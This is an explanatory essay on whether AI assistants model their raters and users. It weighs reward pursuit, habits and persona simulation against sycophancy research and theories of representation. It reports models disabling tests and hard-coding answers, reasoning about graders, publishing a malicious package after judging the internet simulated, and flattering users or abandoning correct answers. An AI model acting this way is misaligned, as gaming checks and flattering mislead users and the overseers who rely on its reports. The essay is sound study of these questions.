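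Readers of nostalgebraist's essay offered other explanations. One thought that task length might matter more than whether the task looks graded, since training tasks tend to be long and unsupervised, while ordinary users step in every few minutes. This reader had told a model to keep working until several hundred tests passed, and came back hours later to find that it had disabled 15 of them and hard-coded the expected answers for another 10. Another reader asked why models that attack test software don't also try to trick the judges of their conversations. This reader considered whether stock phrases might already earn most of the available marks, but doubted it because those judges must also look at substance.

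The sharpest criticism came from Bronson Schoen. He co-authored a study, published by OpenAI, which found that o3 and later models reasoned more about grading and oversight as reinforcement learning went on. Schoen thought nostalgebraist gave far too much weight to his own experience, since other heavy users regularly catch models gaming their tests in everyday coding. He also thought the experiments on beliefs about graders had shown that models adapt to what they think the grader wants.

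Schoen also disputed what Sol's skill at software design shows. nostalgebraist credited the skill to training on answers that a program can check, which Lambert calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. He was struck that the skill had carried over to open-ended conversation while the cheating had not. Schoen replied that companies routinely have models grade work against rubrics written by other models, so training may well have rewarded good design directly. If so, the contrast is less puzzling, and Sol's good conduct in conversation may have come from training on similar conversations.

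nostalgebraist answered that he already believed models adapt to graders, and that he had only ever claimed the behaviour depends on context. Schoen found this much weaker than the impression the essay gives, and said it was unclear what evidence would change his mind. nostalgebraist then ended the exchange.

The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests, since both accept that models pursue reward in some settings. They still disagree about how often this happens in ordinary use. The essay can't settle that, because it rests largely on one person's work with a few models, on tasks he happens to set conversationally. The complaints on the other side have a similar problem, since they come disproportionately from people who leave models alone with very hard tasks. nostalgebraist says he doesn't know whether his idea about contexts that look graded is true, and that somebody should test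 it.

### When reflexes add up

Another reader doubted that reflexes and pursuing reward are different in kind. The philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote that brains, such as a toad's, are built out of simple reflexes. The reader argued that if training becomes more varied, a model's reflexes will become more sophisticated and will draw more on the parts of the network that track the situation.

A model might praise effort when somebody mentions long hours, soften criticism for beginners, and drop compliments for people who write curtly, each as a separate reflex. With ten thousand such reflexes, it would treat most readers roughly as they would like. Assuming that it knew their tastes would then be a good way to predict its answers.

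The difference between having habits and having a model of the reader would show up with an unfamiliar reader, such as a curt beginner who has worked for three weeks and distrusts praise. The three habits would lead to conflicting responses here, while a system with a model of the person could combine these facts and predict the reaction. There is probably no sharp line between the two, just as psychologists have long treated habit and goal-directed action as two ends of a spectrum.

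This objection weakens the general distinction more than the example of Fable's mannerisms. A large set of reflexes could amount to a model of the user only if they responded to facts about the user. The mannerism came back even though Fable could state the relevant fact in its own words.

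## Third account: a simulator of people in general, enacting a character

On the third account, the student with the weak essay was talking to a character drawn from human writing. Pretraining taught the network to imitate all kinds of people, later training got it to play a helpful assistant, and that kind of character tends to be encouraging about essays. The network would need to have learned a lot about people in general, but it wouldn't need to have learned anything about its raters in particular.

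### Why predicting text rewards guessing the author

Suppose a text begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Grammar and botany won't help much with the next few words. It helps more to work out what else a person who believes this is likely to believe. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, uses this example to argue that language models sometimes form rough representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever wrote the text so far, and that these representations then affect what the models write. In symbols, a good predictor computes something like this, summing over possible authors:

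P(next words | text) = Σ P(author | text) × P(next words | author, text)

To see whether a network would learn to do this by itself, Andreas made up an encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, A, another third believe a different set, B, and the rest believe everything in both, contradictions included. Each article consists of ten statements by one author, and nothing in it identifies the author.

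If A and B don't overlap, half of all the statements in the encyclopedia come from A, so a predictor that ignored authorship would always put the chance of an A statement at 50%. An author who believes everything would open with five A statements only one time in 32, so after such an opening the author is almost certainly an A believer, and the chance that the sixth statement also comes from A is over 98%.

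A small network trained on 10,000 of these articles learned about authors. A probe on its internal state at the fifth step identified the author's type 98% of the time, which is about as well as perfect reasoning could do if the two sets don't overlap. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A articles, it wrote like an A believer 89% of the time.

Andreas also describes a 2017 experiment by Radford and colleagues on 82 million Amazon reviews written by real people. They trained a network on the text without the star ratings, and found one neuron whose activity separated favourable from unfavourable reviews with 92% accuracy. By holding that neuron at its highest or lowest value, they could control whether the network wrote praise or complaints.

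None of this involves a judge, but people write for readers. A begging letter, for example, depends on what its writer thinks the recipient wants to hear. A network that predicts such letters well has probably learned something about how writers picture their readers.

### Playing a part

The simplest way to get an assistant from a base model is to put a description of a helpful assistant and some sample dialogue before the user's message. The model then continues the text as such a character might. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes this as role-play. It also adopts the pseudonymous writer janus's idea that the network is a simulator that can run many characters without being any of them.

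The network doesn't have to settle on one character in advance. Several characters may fit the start of a conversation, and each new line rules some of them out. Shanahan and colleagues compare this with a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot is supposed to think of an object. It never picks one, but gives answers that fit its earlier answers. If the player gives up and asks for the object several times, the chatbot may name a different one each time. In the same way, if the student regenerated the reply, a sterner tutor might appear.

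This complicates the idea of a model that hides what it believes. Shanahan and colleagues hold that a dialogue agent has no true voice underneath, since "it is role-play all the way down". In their example, a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup names France as champions. It is playing a well-informed person as of 2018. Similarly, the student's tutor might sincerely admire the essay, as a character, while the network's activations contain enough information to tell that the essay is weak. Christiano and colleagues' distinction between what a network represents and what it reports still applies, but the gap could exist without anyone lying or thinking about a rater.

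Shanahan and colleagues were writing in 2023, mainly about base models. Assistants have since gone through far more post-training, so the description may no longer fit.

### Selecting the Assistant

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, in pretraining, and that post-training mostly selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. On their view, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. To predict an example's effect, a developer should ask what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt, and expect the Assistant to become more like that character.

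This account explains some odd results. Researchers trained models to slip security holes into code, and the models began expressing a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. This didn't happen when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. A person who sabotages code unasked is probably malicious, whereas someone who does it on request may just be following instructions.

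The formula for RLHF's ideal result, in which each answer's probability gets multiplied by e^(β·r), is easy to restate in these terms. Treat the starting model as a mixture of characters. Reweighting the answers then has the same effect as multiplying each character's share by the average of e^(β·r) over that character's answers. In the earlier example, a flatterer's share would rise from 20% to about 65% with β at 5, just as the share of flattering answers did. But a flatterer brings other traits along, and may also agree that London is the capital of France, which no rater ever rewarded. (Actual training only approximates this ideal, and may find other ways to raise the reward.)

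*Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that training a model on third-person stories about human characters could give its Assistant those characters' traits, even though nobody rewarded the Assistant. A model of a judge can't explain this, because the stories contain no judgement of the Assistant's answers. The result is also slightly hard to explain with the persona selection model, because stories about other people aren't direct evidence about the Assistant.

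### What was there before the raters

If post-training only selects and refines, a base model should already contain all the ingredients of the finished character. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) spells out this prediction. It seems to hold for emotion, since probes in *Whether, Not Which* (2026) could read emotion as accurately from base models as from their post-trained versions.

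The best-known evidence for this account of sycophancy is Chen and colleagues' 2025 work on persona vectors, which Marks and colleagues summarise. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait, such as evil, sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. Adding the sycophancy vector to the activations makes the model sycophantic. System prompts, examples in the conversation and further training can push the activations in the same direction. Since a prompt alone can do this, training may be moving the model towards a character it could already play.

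Other work ties sycophancy to human text more directly. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues found features inside a Claude model that were strongly active on pretraining text in which people were being sycophantic. Injecting those features made the Assistant sycophantic too. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) also cites research that tracked persona directions through the pretraining of two open models, including a direction for sycophancy. Directions from early in pretraining still steered the finished assistants.

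I would not be safe, however, to conclude that the judge is irrelevant.

Steering shows that activating this direction can produce flattery, but not what activates it without steering. The cause could be a prediction that this student wants praise, or a habit triggered by any mention of hard work.

How base models behave is less clear than what they represent. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that an early finding of sycophancy in pretrained models did not replicate on OpenAI's base models. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) followed three families of open models through their training. On one test, all the base models already gave up right answers for wrong ones at high rates, although some of their responses were malformed. Across the various measures, the largest rise in sycophancy generally came with supervised fine-tuning, when a model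 imitates example answers and no rater has yet compared its own answers. In the SmolLM3 family, for instance, the rate on that test rose from 24.5% to 53.4% at this stage.

That timing only somewhat favours a character over a model of the judge, because the example answers may come from older assistants that raters had already shaped. Also, one kind of sycophancy, dropping a correct answer simply because the user challenges it, doesn't seem to be inherited from the base model. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* reports that this behaviour is largely absent from the base models in which researchers could measure it, but present after post-training.

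*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) puts the main rise later. In the open model OLMo-3-7B, sycophantic agreement more than doubled during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Most of the increase came from pairs in which one model had supplied the chosen answers and another the rejected ones, rather than from pairs that a GPT model had judged. Across 15 further training runs, the student model's sycophancy closely followed how sycophantic the model supplying the chosen answers was relative to the model supplying the rejected ones.

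So a model can pick up sycophancy from whoever wrote its training data, even where no judge preferred sycophantic answers. We would expect this from a network that makes inferences about writers, but also from one that absorbs habits of phrasing without inferring anything. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the idea that the system models its judge than for the idea that it enacts a character.

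### Training for warmth

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) describe an experiment that bears more directly on character. They expected that in human writing, warm language goes together with not contradicting people, and that a model trained to sound warmer would therefore become less accurate. They took real conversations between people and chatbots and told GPT-4o to rewrite the chatbots' answers in a warmer style without changing the facts. Then they trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten answers.

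On questions with known answers, the warm models made more mistakes than the originals. The gap was 6.8 percentage points on plain questions, 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and 12.1 when the user also expressed an emotion. The warm models did worse when users expressed sadness than when they expressed anger or happiness. Their scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics mostly held up, so the training hadn't simply made them less capable. As a control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style. Those models did about as well as the originals, and sometimes better.

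This training used no rater or reward model, and nothing in it was meant to reward agreement with false claims. As the models learned a tone, they also learned to agree with such claims. One would expect this if training had shifted the Assistant towards a kind of person, the sympathetic friend who would rather not correct you when you're sad.

However, all five models had already been trained as assistants before the experiment began. A preprint of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), acknowledges that the link between warmth and error could come from human text, or from RLHF if raters had systematically rewarded warmth over accuracy. Repeating the warmth training on base models would help separate these explanations.

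The extra errors with sad users also show that enacting a character still involves modelling people. To play a sympathetic friend, a model has to notice that the user is sad. So the third account is compatible with a model that represents its user, as long as it represents them as the other person in the scene and not as a source of reward.

### A different character for each context

Modern assistants also go through a great deal of reinforcement learning on software-graded tasks, where they sometimes cheat in ways that don't suit a helpful character. In *RL creates split personas*, Betley (2026) proposes that this training teaches the model to adopt, in each kind of situation, whichever persona is most likely to earn reward there, with that persona's beliefs as well as its values.

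Suppose a coding environment rewards cheating. Training then teaches the model both that cheating is fine in general and that it is fine in tasks like this one. Training in other environments undoes the general lesson but leaves much of the narrower one, so the model behaves well in conversation and badly in difficult coding tasks.

Betley applies this to a cybersecurity test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on the real internet. The model had reasoned that doing so would be wrong if the internet were real. It then concluded that it was in a simulation because it didn't recognise the certificate authorities securing its connections, though they were genuine. If training never rewarded the model for concluding that its surroundings were real and stopping, it would have favoured the more convenient belief that they were simulated. Similarly, if praising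 essays earns reward, training might produce a tutor who sincerely believes students' work is better than it is.

Betley offers a counterexample to the idea that such models are just trying to please the grader. Betley takes this idea to mean that a single persona works out what each grader wants and acts on it. Developers could train a model to answer with a single token (a word or part of one) whenever the prompt contains "banana". If the model were trying to please a grader, it would have to believe in one who likes one-token answers to messages about bananas. Betley doubts that the model imagines any such grader.

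That seems right, but the example doesn't need a persona either. A habit with a trigger explains it at least as well. Betley doesn't claim to have settled the matter, presents no new experiments, and thinks that both descriptions may be correct for different kinds of misbehaviour. (The study that steered a model towards "automated grading" fits the idea of split personas, but it fits a belief about the grader too.)

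Split personas also don't explain why models mention graders more often as reinforcement learning goes on. Betley suggests, with about 30% confidence, that models use "the grader would want this" as a convenient excuse for whatever they have learned to do. Models may instead reason about the grader because doing so earns more reward. A researcher who co-wrote the work on models' beliefs about graders replied to Betley that it does seem to, at least by the end of training.

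### Where a character explains more, and where it explains too much

The idea of a character is most useful for explaining behaviour that no judge wanted. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology", as though it had a body. Models trained to use archaic names for birds also said that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. It is hard to imagine a grader rewarding either behaviour, but both make sense if the network is drawing on the people in its training text.

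The reverse case would be a model that follows its grader's tastes even when they are arbitrary, and changes its behaviour when it learns that they have changed. An ordinary character has no reason to do that. But one could always propose a character who wants to please graders, and the third account would then explain the same behaviour as the first. The same co-author remarked that there isn't really a "type of guy" who optimises for the approval of OpenAI's leadership, and was unsure what the persona selection model would have predicted in advance about models that please graders.

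A reader of the Anthropic essay complained more broadly that its supporters could have explained the opposite results just as easily. If models trained on insecure code had stayed harmless, supporters could have said that most people who write insecure code are careless, not wicked. This is a fair worry about that example, although much of the code in the experiment looked worse than careless. The complaint is weaker for the 38 states result, since hardly anybody today uses archaic bird names.

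Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence fits several versions of their view. In one experiment, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message that promised a pleasant task if a coin came up heads and a harmful one if it came up tails. The message broke off just before the result, and the model had to continue it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, whereas its base model was typically close to even across variants of the test. The Assistant wasn't speaking, so its preferences shouldn't have affected the result. Those preferences might have spread to other characters, the network might now predict stories that turn out as the Assistant would prefer, or the network might have acquired preferences of its own.

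They also describe a "router", a simple mechanism outside any character that chooses which character to play. If developers trained a model to keep users engaged, the router could learn to switch characters until one held the user's attention. Every character might be sincere even though the system as a whole was seeking approval. The tutor's admiration for the student would then be genuine within the role, but the router would have chosen that role because students like to be admired.

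Some evidence could still count against this account. *how does reinforcement learning affect models* points out that enough pressure from reinforcement learning can make a model's written reasoning less readable to people. If training only chose among human-like characters, the reasoning should stay broadly human. Marks and colleagues reply, in effect, that it is unclear whether the network treats that reasoning as the Assistant's thoughts. But they expect much more post-training to leave more room for behaviour that doesn't come from any persona.

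A stricter definition of a character would help. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) allows a persona to behave differently in different situations but requires its values to stay the same, so that persona and situation together predict behaviour. By this definition, a tutor who is gentle with beginners and blunt with professionals could be one character, but a model that is honest in conversation and cheats on tests would need two. If theorists can add another character for every exception, the account fits any behaviour. The account becomes testable when they identify the character from some of the model's behaviour and predict the rest before observing it, as Ibrahim and colleagues did with warmth.

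Betley makes one such prediction. Anthropic reported that its most recent model stopped its attack once it identified its surroundings as real. Betley thinks this model had probably received less reinforcement learning, and that more of it in environments that reward hacking would train the model to treat those surroundings as a simulation too.

Another experiment could help distinguish a representation of the grader from a character or a habit. Researchers would take a model that already reasons a lot about graders and train it to use very simple language whenever a user mentions a giraffe. Then they would ask it what its grader wants. If it described the giraffe rule, that would be some evidence that it had learned the rule as a fact about its grader. If it followed the rule but didn't connect it with the grader, a habit or a change of character would be the better explanation.

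## What would count as modelling a person

Some of the disagreement between these accounts is about the word "model". A tutor who praises every essay because students usually like praise has learned something about students in general. Whether the tutor also has a model of a particular student depends on how strictly we define the word. Researchers haven't agreed on this even for the popular term "world model", whose meaning *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls "surprisingly ambiguous".

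### A theorem and its title

The title of Conant and Ashby's (1970) theorem, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, seems to prove the first account. If the title is right, a system that reliably wins approval must be a model of its judge. The theorem concerns a regulator that responds to events in some system, where the event and the response together determine an outcome. When a hunter fires at a passing pheasant, for example, the event is the bird's flight, the response is the hunter's aim, and the outcome is a hit or a miss.

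Conant and Ashby measured a regulator's success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is roughly how unpredictable they are:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of outcome z. An outcome that never varies has an entropy of 0, and a fifty-fifty outcome has an entropy of 1 bit. An optimal regulator makes the entropy as low as possible.

The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator has one fixed response to each event. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes responds to the same event in two ways that lead to different outcomes. If it used the response that leads to the more common outcome slightly more often, the outcomes would be more predictable and their entropy would be lower, so the regulator wasn't optimal. All of an optimal regulator's responses to a given event must therefore lead to the same outcome, and the simplest optimal regulator uses only one of them.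 Its behaviour can be written as a table that lists a response for each event, and Conant and Ashby call a regulator that follows such a table a model of the system.

The theorem is much weaker than it sounds. Suppose some of an assistant's readers like praise and others like bluntness, but all of them give gentle praise a thumbs up. The best table then has "gentle praise" in every row, which satisfies the theorem but contains no information about any reader. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) makes the same objection, that the regulator's response could be identical in every situation. The measure of success is also odd, since an assistant that everybody always dislikes has an entropy of 0, the best possible score.

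The "every" in Conant and Ashby's title overstates their result, since they acknowledged that some optimal regulators are not models and dismissed these as "unnecessarily complex". *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) adds that the theorem depends on premises that are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the theorem that does cover every good regulator, by changing what it means to have a model. A regulator succeeds if it keeps things within some acceptable range, as a thermostat might keep a room between 19 and 25 degrees. For each internal state of the regulator, an observer lists the states of the world that can occur alongside it while regulation is working, and treats that list as what the regulator "believes". The paper shows that when new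 evidence comes in, these lists change as the beliefs of a careful but sometimes forgetful reasoner would.

By this standard even a doorstop has a model, because its single internal state counts as a "belief" that never changes. A detective who rules out suspects as clues arrive is at the other extreme. Virgo and colleagues accept both cases, and say that the model belongs as much to the observer as to the system. So we can't use their theorem to determine whether an assistant models its judge in any interesting sense. But it does suggest looking at how much the assistant's internal state changes as it learns about the judge.

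### When an agent has to predict its world

Richens and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion by assuming a more capable agent. Their agent can pursue many different goals, including long sequences of sub-goals, in an environment it can observe completely. They prove that if the agent does well enough at these goals, someone could work out from its choices alone how the environment responds to its actions.

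The proof gives the agent either-or goals. As a simplified example, suppose a robot presses a worn button that works with some fixed probability. We tell the robot to make the button work either at most k times in 100 presses or more than k times, and to signal at the start which goal it has chosen. A competent robot will choose the likelier one. If its choice switches when k is about 70, the button must work about 70% of the time. Anyone can recover that number from the robot's choices, even if the robot never wrote it down.

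For an event with true probability P, the error in the recovered probability is at most:

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here n is the number of sub-goals the agent can handle in sequence, and δ is the fraction by which its success rate may fall short of the best possible. For a fifty-fifty event and a flawless agent, the error is at most 0.1 when n is 51, and at most 0.01 when n is 5,001. Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents in a small random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The method recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

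The other theorem may matter more for chat assistants. An agent that optimizes only for the immediate result of its next action needn't have learned these probabilities. It has to choose the action most likely to work, but it would make the same choice whether two actions had chances of 90% and 80% or of 20% and 10%. An assistant that writes one reply and receives one score is close to this case, if the whole reply counts as a single action. An agent that has to keep an overseer's approval through many steps over hours of work is more likely to need a predictive model of that person.

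The original proof also assumes that the agent sees everything relevant, but nobody can observe a judge's beliefs directly. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment, and to agents with a narrower range of abilities. Even where the result applies, the agent need only have learned how the judge will react, not why. And as Richens and colleagues point out, they proved that the agent's behaviour encodes a model of its environment, not that the agent uses that model to plan or knows anything in a deeper sense.

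### What makes an internal state a representation

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three criteria for deciding whether a network's activations represent a property. Activations represent a property if they carry information about it, if the system uses that information for its task, and if they could in principle misrepresent it.

Suppose a language model wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has encoded "waltzes" as a verb. To check for information, the researcher trains a probe to read parts of speech from the activations and tests it on new sentences. To check for use, the researcher erases that information and sees whether the model gets worse at its task in the expected way. To check for error, the researcher changes the activations to indicate a noun and sees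 whether the model now classifies the sentence as grammatical.

The model's output has to change in the expected way. A model continuing "the man with the children" might give "is" a 99% chance and "are" 1%. If erasing the information about singular and plural makes the two equally likely, the model was probably using that information. If the model writes "was" instead, the researcher has disturbed something else. The same activations can carry information about many properties, so Harding wants researchers to check that the others stay roughly as they were. Someone who steers an assistant towards "this reader is an expert" should likewise check that they haven't just made the assistant more formal.

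Philosophers disagree about whether the possibility of error belongs on the list of criteria. One reason to include it is that it separates representation from information, which in the usual strict sense can't be false. Smoke, for example, carries information about fire but is never mistaken. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) draws this distinction. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the criterion, on the grounds that citing a representation or a misrepresentation doesn't by itself explain why a system succeeded or failed.

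Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask when a model's internal state should be called a belief. They find the criterion redundant for this purpose, because anything that labels sentences true or false can mislabel them. They give four requirements, which a system can meet to varying degrees. The state should be accurate on questions where we'd expect the model to know the answer. It should be coherent, so that a model that believes the cup is to the right of the dog also believes the dog is to the left of the cup. It should be uniform, so that the same decoding method works for cities, numbers and job applicants. The model should also use the state, so that if someone flips its belief that umbrellas keep people dry, it might recommend a newspaper instead of an umbrella in the rain.

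They have good reason not to trust accuracy alone. Researchers can only train a probe for truth on settled facts, where "true" coincides with other properties, such as "true and believed by most Westerners". In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein took probes that had seemed to detect what a model believed and added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

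A serious problem in looking for a model of a judge is that a probe meant to find what a network represents as true may instead find what it represents people as believing, or the reverse. Only questions that people get wrong can show which of the two the probe has found.

To meet the coherence requirement, the system's view of a judge should stay the same when someone merely rewords the question. The model can still contain contradictions, and an accurate model of a muddled judge will, because people contradict themselves.

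### Dennett's less demanding standard

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes a strategy we all use to predict each other's behaviour. We treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett thought that any system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively in this way really does have beliefs, and that we don't need to find anything in particular inside it to say so. On this standard, an assistant has beliefs about its judge if we can predict its answers well by supposing that it does.

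Dennett (1991) argues in *Real Patterns* that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than a complete list, so this account does not make belief a matter of taste. He uses pictures made of 900 black and white dots. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, but if a picture is mostly black and white bars, describing the bars and then listing the exceptions is much shorter.

Suppose, similarly, that an assistant praises or criticises one essay from each of 1,000 people. Listing its responses takes 1,000 bits, and identifying one person takes about 10. The rule "it praises anyone who mentions hard work" has 60 exceptions, so describing the responses this way takes about 600 bits, plus a few for the rule. The rule "it praises anyone who would enjoy praise" has 20 exceptions and takes about 200 bits, but it is harder to apply because one must first find out what each person enjoys.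 Both descriptions are shorter than the list, so both patterns are real. Dennett imagines two gamblers who bet on different patterns in the same data and both get rich, and he sees no need to decide which is right.

On Dennett's view, the first and second accounts could both be true of the same assistant. The ten thousand reflexes that together make the assistant treat readers as they would like might amount to beliefs about readers, because he doesn't require a system to represent its rules explicitly.

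Dennett's critics worry that his standard counts too many things as having beliefs. Richens and colleagues note that one can attribute beliefs and desires even to an agent that acts completely at random. Dennett can reply that this doesn't shorten the description of its behaviour, because random behaviour can't be summarised. Thermostats are harder to exclude, because Dennett is willing to say that a thermostat turns off the boiler when it "comes to believe" the room is warm enough. Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter rule, the "unity condition", which allows us to speak of beliefs only when doing so ties together events that otherwise have little in common. A thermostat fails this condition because it does only one thing, for one physical reason.

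Dennett's standard is enough for someone who only wants to predict what an assistant will say. A developer who wants to remove the assistant's flattery, or to know whether it will persist through further training, has reason to want a stricter standard.

### Four tests and three cases

These standards suggest four tests for whether a system represents its judge. The read-out test is whether a probe trained on the system's internal state can recover some fact about the judge in cases it wasn't trained on. The use test is whether changing that internal state changes the system's output as expected, without affecting unrelated things. The disagreement test is whether the system can represent the judge as believing something that the system itself represents as false. The variation test is whether the representation changes when a judge with different views takes over.

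The read-out and use tests come from Harding, and the doorstop shows why the variation test is needed. The disagreement test adapts Harding's criterion about error. Harding asks whether a system could be wrong about something, for instance by mistaking a beginner for an expert. The disagreement test checks for a different ability, which is representing somebody else as wrong.

A thermostat does surprisingly well on these tests. Its dial position carries information about how warm the occupant wants the room, the boiler's behaviour depends on the dial, and the setting changes for another occupant, though only if that occupant turns the dial. But suppose the room is at 21 degrees and the occupant, who has a fever, is convinced that it is freezing. The thermostat has a temperature reading and a setting, but nothing in it represents the occupant's mistaken belief about the temperature.

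Suppose a salesperson follows the rule of always complimenting a customer's taste before mentioning the price. The rule reflects a fact about customers in general, and it affects what the salesperson says. But every customer gets the same compliment, and the rule doesn't refer to what any of them believes. Its author may have thought hard about vanity, but a new recruit can follow it without thinking about customers. Similarly, a model can learn to express sympathy from a rubric whose author thought about users' feelings, without representing those feelings itself. Salespeople usually know much more about customers than this rule contains, so watching someone follow it tells us little about what else they know.

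The third case is a friend who knows that you think the last train leaves at midnight, when it leaves at half past eleven. If someone asks her, she can say both when the train leaves and when you think it leaves. She texts you at eleven to tell you to hurry, but wouldn't have if she thought you had checked the timetable. She doesn't text another guest who knows the right time. She passes all four tests, and she uses her model of you to correct you. She could have used the same knowledge to please you by agreeing that there's time for another drink, so passing the tests doesn't make a system sycophantic.

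### Why the judge has to be wrong

Developmental psychologists devised the false-belief task to find out when children understand that other people can be mistaken. In the best-known version, a child watches a doll called Sally put a marble in a basket and leave. Another doll, Anne, moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks where she will look for it. Most three-year-olds point to the box, where the marble is, while most five-year-olds point to the basket.

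If Sally had stayed and watched, a child could have correctly answered "the box" either by understanding Sally's mind or by thinking only about where the marble was. Similarly, when a user is right, an assistant may agree because it represents the user's view or because it represents the facts, and its answer is the same either way. Only cases where the judge is mistaken can therefore reveal a human simulator, which answers by predicting what its judge would believe.

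Saying "the basket" once doesn't prove much either. A simple rule, such as "people look where they last put things", gives the same answer, and a language model has probably read the story many times. Changing the details helps, for example by having Anne tell Sally what she did or by making the basket transparent. Dennett observes that we attribute a false belief to somebody only with a story about how they came to hold it, and that this story consists mostly of true beliefs. A system that really represents Sally's mistake should also represent that she saw the marble go into the basket and wasn't there when it moved.

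### Verdicts, types and persons

A system can pass some of these tests without modelling a person. It might model only verdicts, as a reward model does, or a type of judge, such as a beginner or a schoolteacher, and expect the judge to like what such people usually like. It might instead model a particular person, including their beliefs and tastes, and revise that model as it learns more.

A model of verdicts can come close to passing the disagreement test, because it may predict that the judge will approve of an answer the system represents as false. But it could have learned each prediction separately. Your friend can instead use one fact about you, that you think the train leaves at midnight, to predict many reactions. You'll agree that there is time for dessert, refuse a taxi at eleven, and be surprised to find the platform empty. This is Bennett's unity condition applied to the judge,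 and roughly what Herrmann and Levinstein mean by coherence and uniformity. If changing one internal state changed a system's predictions about all these reactions together, that would be good evidence that it represents a belief and not just a collection of scores.

The standards differ in how much they require:

| Standard | What "modelling the judge" requires |
|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby | Less than a model of verdicts, since the response can be the same for every judge |
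| Richens and colleagues | A model of verdicts, for agents that must win approval over many steps |
| Harding | Whichever property the researcher has chosen to look for: a verdict, a type or one person's belief |
| Herrmann and Levinstein, applied to the judge's beliefs | At least a type of judge with a connected set of beliefs |
| Dennett | Whichever of the three best predicts the system's behaviour for the effort involved |

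On Harding's criteria, evidence that a network represents one property doesn't show that it represents another. A network may represent its user as an expert without representing anything about what the user believes.

"Modelling the people who judge" suggests more than predicting their scores. A reasonable minimum is that the system represents a type of judge who has beliefs, and represents some of those beliefs as mistaken. Requiring a model of a particular person is fair when the judge is a user, who takes part in the conversation, but too strict for raters, because a network trained on their pooled judgements is likely to learn, at most, what a typical rater would think.

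## What a reward model keeps of its raters

In RLHF, raters' judgements reach the assistant only as scores from a reward model, so the reward model might already contain a model of the raters. It compresses thousands of their judgements and loses some of what they thought.

### Ten raters and one score

Suppose ten raters compare two replies to the student with the weak essay. Six always choose the flattering reply and four always choose the accurate one. The pooled preference for flattery is 0.6, which the usual formula turns into a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. None of the raters has this 0.6 preference, since each would pick the same reply every time.

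Ten undecided raters who each chose flattery 60% of the time would have produced the same data, so the reward model can't distinguish the two groups. A developer might still want to treat them differently, perhaps by offering the first group two styles of assistant.

Training then exaggerates the compromise in favor of flattery. Many papers use β for the weight on staying close to the starting model, which is the inverse of the β used earlier. With that weight at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of flattery by 1.5^10, or about 58. A model that initially chose each reply half the time would end up flattering about 98% of the time, and the four raters who wanted accuracy would almost never get it.

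### What the raters had rewarded

*Towards understanding sycophancy in language models*, the founding study in this area, looked for the source of sycophancy in raters' comparisons. The team, mostly at Anthropic, began with four tests of how Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 behaved:

- A user asked for comments on an argument, a poem or a solution to a maths problem. The comments were more positive if the user claimed to like the text and more negative if the user claimed to dislike it.
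- A user questioned the assistant's answer and asked if it was sure. Assistants often dropped correct answers, even ones they had called highly confident, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.
- A user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. This reduced accuracy by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2.
- A user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet. Assistants that could name the right poet when asked still often repeated the error, for example by discussing John Donne's "Song" as Sylvia Plath's.

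To test whether raters had encouraged this, the team took 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset. GPT-4 described each pair of replies by 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's views. A logistic regression then predicted the rater's choice from a weighted sum of these features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, though not always the best. Raters also favoured truthful replies, and no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%.

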